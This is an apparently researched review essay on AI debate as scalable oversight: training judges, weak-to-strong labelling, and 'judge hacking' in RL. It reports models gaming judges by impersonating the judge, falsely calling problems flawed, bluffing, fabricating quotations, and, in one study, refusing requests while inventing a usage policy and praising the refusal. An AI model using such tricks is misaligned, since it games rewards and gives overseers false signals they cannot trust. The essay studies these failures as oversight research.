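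This failure could matter for the plan that Bowman and Lanham drafted, in which judge and debaters learn together. The debaters argue badly early in such training, and the judge might learn to ignore them before they improve. Radhakrishnan's judge kept improving as it trained alongside a changing debater, but it couldn't read the story, so ignoring the arguments would have hurt its accuracy much more. When the judge can see the material a question is about, it might be better to train the debaters first.

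The judge's dependence on familiar debates also makes another finding harder to interpret. George and colleagues had a GPT-3.5 judge, trained only on GPT-4o's best-of-four debates, assess several debaters. The judge was more accurate with debaters that had higher Elo ratings, as debate's supporters would hope. The reader mentioned earlier objected that weaker debaters' transcripts might simply look less familiar to the judge, and added that choosing the best of four drafts should have raised GPT-4o's Elo rating but had not.

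George replied that an untrained judge gave the debaters roughly the same Elo ratings. Their ranking therefore doesn't depend on what the judge had seen in training. George also expected that training a separate judge on each debater's transcripts would produce much the same graph, and pointed out that the lack of a rise in Elo was within the margin of error.

The first part of this reply is convincing, but it concerns who wins debates, and the objection was mainly about how often the verdict is right. On that, George offered a prediction instead of a result. The scores in the table might settle the matter if the GPT-3.5 judge that scored 69.75% trained on GPT-3.5's own debates. In that case, both judges were used to their debaters, and the one judging the stronger debaters scored 3.4 points higher. According to the published description, the GPT-3.5 judge trained on the same 500 examples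 as the blind one, but this could mean only that they shared the same questions.

### Using a trained judge to improve the debaters

Arnesen and colleagues wanted a trained judge mainly for training debaters. Their debater was Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on earlier debates by people and GPT-4-Turbo so that it could argue and quote from the story.

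Then the model debated copies of itself. At each turn, one side wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each. The judge's final confidence in that side, $C_0$ after the first version and $C_1$ after the second, showed which version had worked better. Arnesen and colleagues converted the difference into a probability that the first speech is better,

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-7(C_0 - C_1)}},$$

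and trained the debater to prefer one speech over the other to that degree. If the judge ended 80% confident after one version and 60% after the other, the target was about 80%. If the two had led to the same confidence, it was 50%, and the debater had no reason to prefer either. This used more of the judge's information than simply recording which version won, and in a trial it produced stronger debaters.

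By the end of training, the debater beat an earlier version of itself 82.5% of the time, and the judge's accuracy had risen by four percentage points. The judge had never trained on this debater's transcripts and stayed fixed while the debater learned, so the gain came from better debating. The experiment needed correct answers only for scoring, not for rewarding the debater.

Arnesen and colleagues give a p-value below $10^{-6}$ for this effect, which looks too low for a four-point gain on 433 test questions. Even if the gain came from about 17 questions changing from wrong to right and none changing from right to wrong, a simple test on one verdict per question would give a p-value of about $10^{-5}$. The calculation must have used several debates per question, and debates on the same question aren't independent. The gain is probably real, but less certain than the reported p-value suggests.

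Training made the debater quote almost twice as much of the story, which is a plausible reason the judge improved. Consultants trained the same way did not make the judge more accurate. They quoted less, and in their second speech they mostly repeated the quotations from their first.

The trained debaters also did well with a judge that had not been used to train them. When an untrained GPT-4o judged the debates, its ranking of the debaters at different stages of training agreed almost perfectly with the trained judge's (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned to exploit the preferences of the judge they were trained with.

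This experiment shows that a trained judge can be good enough to teach debaters something useful. We can learn little from it about direct QA, because no judge answered alone and the story was hidden. The judge was also far more capable than the debaters, whereas oversight is meant for cases where the judge is less capable.

### Passing the benefit on to a stronger model

A judge's verdicts can also serve as labels for training another model. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) combined debate with a method that trains a strong model on labels from a weaker one. The hope is that the stronger model will learn what the labels have in common without copying every mistake.

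Lang and colleagues used Qwen-7B as the weak model and Qwen-14B as the strong one. For each question, two copies of the strong model debated in three turns whether a proposed answer was correct. The researchers fine-tuned the weak model on questions, debates and correct answers together, much as in the other experiments. The weak model then labelled new questions, and the strong model trained on those labels.

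The table gives the strong model's final accuracy on three sets of questions about science, Wikipedia articles and everyday situations:

| Who supplied the labels | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weak model, trained without debates | 91.5% | 88.0% | 88.2% |
| One weak model, trained with debates | 91.7% | 88.2% | 88.4% |
| Four weak models sharing the same debates | 91.8% | 88.3% | 88.4% |
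| Four weak models, each with different debates | 92.6% | 88.7% | 88.8% |
| Correct answers | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.8% |

Lang and colleagues emphasise the fourth row, which on SciQ recovers 76.5% of the performance gap, compared with 44.1% for ordinary labels. But the gap is only 3.4 points, so the improvement is 1.1 points of accuracy. They also report success on a fourth dataset, about which of two chatbot replies people preferred. There the strong model scored 50.8% even with correct labels, which is close to chance, so the reported 70% recovery means very little.

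The second row is closest to the proposal for limited fine-tuning, and it shows a gain of just 0.2 points on each dataset. Most of the benefit appeared only when four weak models each read a different debate about the same question. Four models that shared one debate did hardly better than one model, so averaging over models wasn't enough. A single debate may depend a good deal on which arguments the debaters happen to make, and using several debates evens this out. Running four debates for each question takes a lot of compute.

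Nothing was hidden from the weak model, and the baseline had trained on the same questions without debates, so this experiment could have been a second close test. But Lang and colleagues don't report how accurate the weak model was after training with debates. Debates might have improved the weak model's accuracy a lot and the strong model's only slightly, because the strong model was already good at ignoring bad labels. Or the weak model, which already scored 86–90% on these three tasks, may have had little to gain from a 14-billion-parameter model only twice its size.

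### Research since then

No published experiment appears to report all four scores (with and without debate, each before and after training) for a judge that can see the whole question. Radhakrishnan's experiment reports all four, but the judge couldn't see the story. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael called George's MMLU-Pro results "very preliminary" and said the field needed more evidence.

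Later research has mostly changed parts of the system other than the judge. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reviewed the use of debate in training, and their examples were about improving the model that argues or answers. Elasky and colleagues varied the judge's size and instructions but did not fine-tune it. Kenton and colleagues deliberately kept their judge fixed. They contrast this with Lang and colleagues' approach and explain that they want the debate itself to make a weak judge's verdicts more reliable.

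Researchers have good reason to keep the judge fixed. Heavy training may make a judge that stands in for a person a worse stand-in, and if the judge and debaters change together, it is hard to tell which caused an improvement. But keeping the judge fixed also means that the judges in the training experiments are now old. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Qwen-7B all date from 2024 or earlier. Current models might not need training to judge debates, as GPT-5.2's improvement without training suggests, or they might gain more from it because they can follow harder arguments.

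The judges in these experiments were also tested on the same kind of question they had trained on. Judges trained on debates about QuALITY stories judged debates about other QuALITY stories, and judges trained on MMLU-Pro were tested on other MMLU-Pro questions. An overseer would need the skill to carry over to subjects where nobody has the answers. MMLU-Pro covers many subjects and George and colleagues published their code, so a researcher could train a judge on debates about law and history, for example, and test it on chemistry.

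## Does the judge hold up when debaters are trained to win?

A judge can do well on a fixed set of debates and still fail once its verdicts are used to reward debaters in training. Suppose a judge is wrong 10% of the time because it accepts any solution that ends with a confident summary. A model in training produces solutions in many styles, and the styles that win become more common. Soon every solution ends with a confident summary, and the judge is wrong far more than 10% of the time. Judge hacking is when a model wins this way, through the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right.

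Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured the effect without any debate. Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics problems. The reward was higher the more likely a judge thought it that the answer was correct. The judge had no answer key and stayed frozen, meaning that it did not learn during the experiment. These are some of the results on new problems, before training and after 150 steps:

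| Model in training | Judge | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

The judges accepted more and more answers while accuracy stayed flat or fell. Some of the wrong answers looked very much like good ones. In one that the 7B judge accepted, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model gained 5.4 points, so the same training could teach it something. (The smaller model showed no clear gain even then.)

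### Adding a critic to the training

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, August 2026) tested whether a critic can prevent this. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model's verdicts replace human ratings. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. The researchers had the answers but used them only for scoring.

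One model played both proposer and critic, with different prompts. Each debate in training went like this:

1. The proposer reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private, and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favour the proposer, the proposer earns 0.75 and the critic earns the remaining 0.25.
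4. A critic that goes over the word limit loses some reward, in proportion to the excess. A player that doesn't put its private reasoning in the required format gets −1 instead of its reward.

To learn which solutions and critiques work, the model has to try several from the same starting point. The training program randomly picks either the proposer's turn or the critic's, so about half of each batch trains each role. On the proposer's turn, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, and each gets its own critique and verdicts. On the critic's turn, the model writes several critiques of one solution. If six of the eight votes still favor the solution after one critique but only two do after another, the first critique gets a reward of 0.25 and the second gets 0.75. The model then becomes more likely to write critiques like the second, whether or not the solution was wrong.

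The main baseline was answer-only grading. In a third version, an answer key supplied the reward.

### A slightly higher peak that lasts

With a critic, the model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, 2.1 points above the peak with answer-only grading. That closes 45% of the 4.7-point gap between the peaks with answer-only grading and with an answer key. The gain is probably real, but the published margins of error, taken at face value, mean the share of the gap closed could be anywhere from about 15% to 75%. That range is too narrow because, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent. They also had only one run with the answer key.

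The judge solved 66.7% of the new problems on its own, and the model in training started slightly below that. After training with debate, the model scored eight points higher than the judge. About six of those points came without a critic, so a weaker judge can improve a stronger model just by marking its answers. This works even if the verdicts aren't very accurate, as long as they favour right solutions on average.

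Comparing peak accuracies understates the practical difference, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and so doesn't know when to stop training. Under answer-only grading, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising, and the Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth declined steadily. With a critic, the correlation held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

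Without a critic, the proposer learned crude tricks, such as writing comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic and declaring problems flawed. The impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the proposer didn't pick up these habits, although it still skipped steps and occasionally called a problem flawed.

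A simple filter might have blocked the impersonation, so it's unclear how much of debate's advantage would remain against a baseline with better defenses. Kenton and colleagues tried two other remedies without a critic, and both did worse than answer-only grading. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking. Making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made its accuracy fall faster afterward.

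The debate runs also differed from the baseline in more than the critic. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by three quarters, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. At any given step, the proposer in a debate had therefore probably learned less, including about how to fool the judge. This could explain part of the delay in hacking, though it explains the higher peak less easily. There is some evidence that hacking was not merely delayed. When the researchers matched players from different stages of training, neither side clearly improved after about 40% of the run. A baseline trained at the lower rate would be a better check.

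### Critics can hack the judge too

Critics won almost every time in the early runs without a word limit, so Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default unless something restricts the players. Word limits of up to 150 words worked, but at 150 words the critic was already using bold type and emphatic language, and it occasionally dominated.

Asking the critic to be honest didn't help. The standard prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but it got more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, and by the end it rarely conceded anything. A second prompt, which told it to make the strongest case against every solution, produced the same behaviour. Some of the critic's objections were to steps that the proposer had skipped, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

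The same thing happened when the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers. At first it obeyed, sometimes clumsily, as when it wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then taught it to ignore the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. This is encouraging, but a prompt is a mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might not stop as easily.

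In a 2026 experiment by another team, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters played both proposer and critic, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. With that judge, the proposer became more accurate with a critic than without one. But the critic learned to hack the judge by condemning every solution in harsh, emphatic terms, and the judge began to reject correct ones. In a four-turn version, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

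It may seem odd that a proposer can improve while its judge gets worse. The explanation is probably that the proposer learns from the difference between the rewards for right and wrong solutions. The following numbers are invented, and assume that half of the solutions are right:

| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Extra reward for being right | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
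| Before training | 90% | 40% | 50 points | 75% |
| Proposer has hacked the judge | 98% | 95% | 3 points | 51.5% |
| Critic has hacked the judge | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 60% |

Both kinds of hacking make the verdicts less accurate, but in the last row the proposer still does better when it is right. If the critic wins every time, as in the early runs without a word limit, right and wrong answers earn the proposer the same reward, so it has nothing to learn from. In either case, a developer who wants to use the verdicts themselves, for instance to catch a deployed model's errors, no longer has a good judge.

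Several differences in set-up could explain why critics did more damage in the Qwen experiment. The critics could write up to 768 tokens per turn, or roughly 550 words. The problems were also easier for the Qwen model, which Kenton and colleagues point out had largely mastered them before training. They think this is why the other team limited how long the model could reason. If most solutions are right, a critic has few real errors to find and can earn reward mainly by inventing some. The critic also spoke last, but that can't be the whole explanation, because it spoke last in the main Gemini experiment too. The Qwen results come from a single run of each protocol, so the difference may also be partly due to chance.

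### Letting the proposer reply

In the experiment mentioned earlier, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. Its verdicts were then most stable when the proposer could answer the critique, less stable with a critique alone, and least stable with neither. In early trials, a rebuttal had not helped the standard judge, apparently because one critique was already enough to keep its verdicts stable.

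The transcripts are less encouraging than the scores. Against the weakened judge, the critic bluffed, made up quotations from the solution and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem. In its rebuttal, the proposer answered with capital letters, bold type and accusations of its own. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had read both sides. (With three turns instead of two, only about a third of each batch trains the solution itself, so slower learning may again account for some of the difference.)

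### Does the critic need to be trained?

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment examined which parts of debate training matter, using best-of-N selection as a substitute for training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, usually Qwen3.6-35B, then read each exchange and estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

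With all the scores in hand, the researchers could calculate what a better-optimised player would do. Suppose a player draws $n$ of its $N$ solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and submits the one with the highest score. The solution ranked $k$-th from the bottom then has a probability of

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

of being the one submitted. With 50 solutions, the top one goes forward 2% of the time when $n=1$ and 18% of the time when $n=10$. The researchers applied the same formula in reverse to the critic, which wants the lowest score. They could therefore strengthen either player while leaving the other alone, which is hard to do in a real training run.

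On ten programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critique reversed this, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On visual puzzles, selecting by the judge's score worked well even without a critic. On formal proofs, the critique helped but the rebuttal made things worse. Extra thinking tokens for the proposer, matching the length of a debate, did not explain the gains on programming and puzzles, but on proofs they helped more than the debate did.

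Choosing the strongest critiques instead of ordinary ones made no clear difference to the proposer's accuracy in any of the three areas. The experiment had only 28 questions, too few to detect a small effect. Stronger critiques did help on some individual questions, typically by giving an input on which the program failed.

The group's own example shows that the judge may not have checked such inputs. The program was meant to calculate how many moves a random walk needs, on average, to visit every point of a network. In one simple case, the walker starts in the middle of a line of three points. The first move reaches one end, and getting from there to the other end takes four moves on average, so the answer is 5. The program gives 6. A weak critique worked through this case, also got 6 and concluded that the program was right there by accident, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance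 of being correct. When a stronger critique stated that the answer was 4, the judge's estimate fell to zero. The judge was right to reject the program, but rewarding a critique with a false calculation would have taught the critic that stating a number confidently is enough.

Kenton and colleagues report nearly the opposite about training. In their preliminary runs, grading with a fixed critic was no better than answer-only grading, and they conclude that the critic has to train along with the proposer. The two findings may be compatible. Best-of-N selection chooses separately for each question, and only among outputs the proposer already produces. Reinforcement learning can find a trick that works on every question, and a fixed critic that doesn't object to the trick at first never will. Arcadia Alignment likewise suggests that optimising the critic may start to matter only once the proposer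 has learned to beat the fixed one. Settling this would take full training runs that differ only in whether the critic learns.

### Would a better judge help?

One of Kenton and colleagues' side experiments suggests that the judge was the bottleneck. They froze the proposer and used the answer key to reward the critic in two ways. The critic learned well when rewarded for saying correctly whether a solution was right, but slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to the right verdict. It could recognise the truth but had trouble convincing the judge. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to persuade. Fine-tuning the judge on debates with known answers might help with both problems.

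Wang's results also suggest that the quality of the judge matters. Before training, Wang measured how often each judge scored a right answer above a wrong one. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, the judges that did this more often ended up accepting fewer wrong answers (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14).

Wang uses the same data to question a claim by Kenton and colleagues that hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the model in training. If the gap in ability determined the outcome, a judge with a bigger advantage over the model should take longer to be hacked. In one comparison planned in advance, the judge with the bigger advantage was hacked 3.5 times sooner, but it was also the worse judge of the two. Twelve pairings are too few to tell whether the gap or the judge's own quality explains the results. In all but one of the pairings, the judge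 was also at least as large as the model it supervised, whereas humans supervising superhuman systems would be less capable than those systems.

A judge's score on a fixed test can also be misleading. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models to imitate the scores that a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, gave to answers on varied requests. Some judges learned to give a score straight away, while others learned to reproduce the larger model's reasoning first. After fine-tuning, both kinds agreed with the larger model to a fairly similar degree.

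Models trained against the judges that didn't reason got higher and higher scores from those judges, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Models trained against the reasoning judges scored very well with gpt-oss-120b too. When the researchers read the answers, however, they found that one of these models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and add an assessment praising its own refusal. This also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a popular benchmark. On creative writing, the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above several much stronger models.

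Liu and colleagues had already added a rule to the judges' instructions to guard against answers written to win high scores. The reasoning judges were harder to exploit in obvious ways, but they passed on whatever weakness they shared with the model that had taught them. No critic took part in this experiment. A critic could have pointed out that the policy didn't exist, but this would have helped only if the judge believed the critic.

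This result also weakens a common safeguard, checking the debaters with a second judge that wasn't used to train them. Arnesen and colleagues used one to show that their consultants had learned to exploit the first judge's preferences. The check works when the two judges have different weaknesses, but in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the same trick also worked on a judge from another company.

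### Frozen or updated?

A frozen judge has a fixed set of errors that debaters can search for. If the judge keeps learning, it can correct those errors as debaters discover them, but the trainer needs new debates with known answers because old transcripts don't contain the new tricks. Kenton and colleagues prefer debate to repeatedly updating the judge. They argue that debate is more likely to keep up with more capable models because it uses those models' own abilities to help the judge.

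A developer could train the judge and the debaters together. The nearest precedent is the experiment in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, but it lasted only 50 steps and used only questions with known answers. A developer might include some problems with known answers in the training and retrain the judge whenever its verdicts on them became less accurate. The experiments by Kenton and colleagues, Wang, and Liu and colleagues all kept the judge fixed while the other model learned, so they can't show whether this would work or whether the debaters would find new errors in the judge faster than retraining could correct them.

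Such a plan also depends on whether hacking on problems with known answers resembles hacking on problems without them. Kenton and colleagues have indirect evidence that it does, from repeating their training with a fifth of the data. When the answer key provided the reward, the model did much better on the problems it had trained on than on new ones, but the difference was smaller when the judge provided the reward. They infer that ways of persuading a judge carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does, because the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes everywhere. A trick learned on a few problems could therefore work on all of them, so it should also show up on the problems that a developer can check.

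However, all of these problems were in mathematics. A judge fine-tuned on mathematics might become hard to hack in that subject but stay easy to hack on legal questions or research plans. None of the three experiments trained debaters against a judge on one subject and then measured judge hacking on a very different one.

### Errors a debater can choose

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata consider debates that keep splitting a claim into smaller ones. They argue that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, as Carro and colleagues report.

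A simple calculation shows why even a very accurate judge may not be safe. Suppose the judge is right about 99% of the small claims on which a debate could end. If the final claim were picked at random, the judge would be wrong in only one debate in a hundred. But a dishonest debater who knows the judge's weaknesses, and can steer towards any of 100 such claims, needs only one that the judge gets wrong. If the errors are scattered independently, the chance that there is one is

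$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

Elasky and colleagues found that in 35–70% of the cases where a judge wrongly approved a program, the judge had run only the test cases that the debaters supplied. A proposer trained against such a judge would have an incentive to supply tests that its program passes.

Voudouris and colleagues think that a jury of diverse judges might reduce the danger. If three judges each get 1% of claims wrong independently, their majority is wrong on about 0.03%. The chance that a debater can find a claim among 100 that will be judged wrongly then falls from 63% with one judge to about 3%. If all three judges have the same blind spots, it stays at 63%. The benefit therefore depends on how different the judges' mistakes are, which is a problem for panels of models.

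Human judges also share blind spots. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* cites evidence that even trained judges are prone to hindsight bias and to anchoring, where an initial figure pulls later estimates towards it. The panels that Carro and colleagues tested had an easier task, because the debaters argued for statements chosen in advance and had not trained against the panels. The results therefore show how panels perform on average, not how they would perform against a debater that looks for claims they get wrong.
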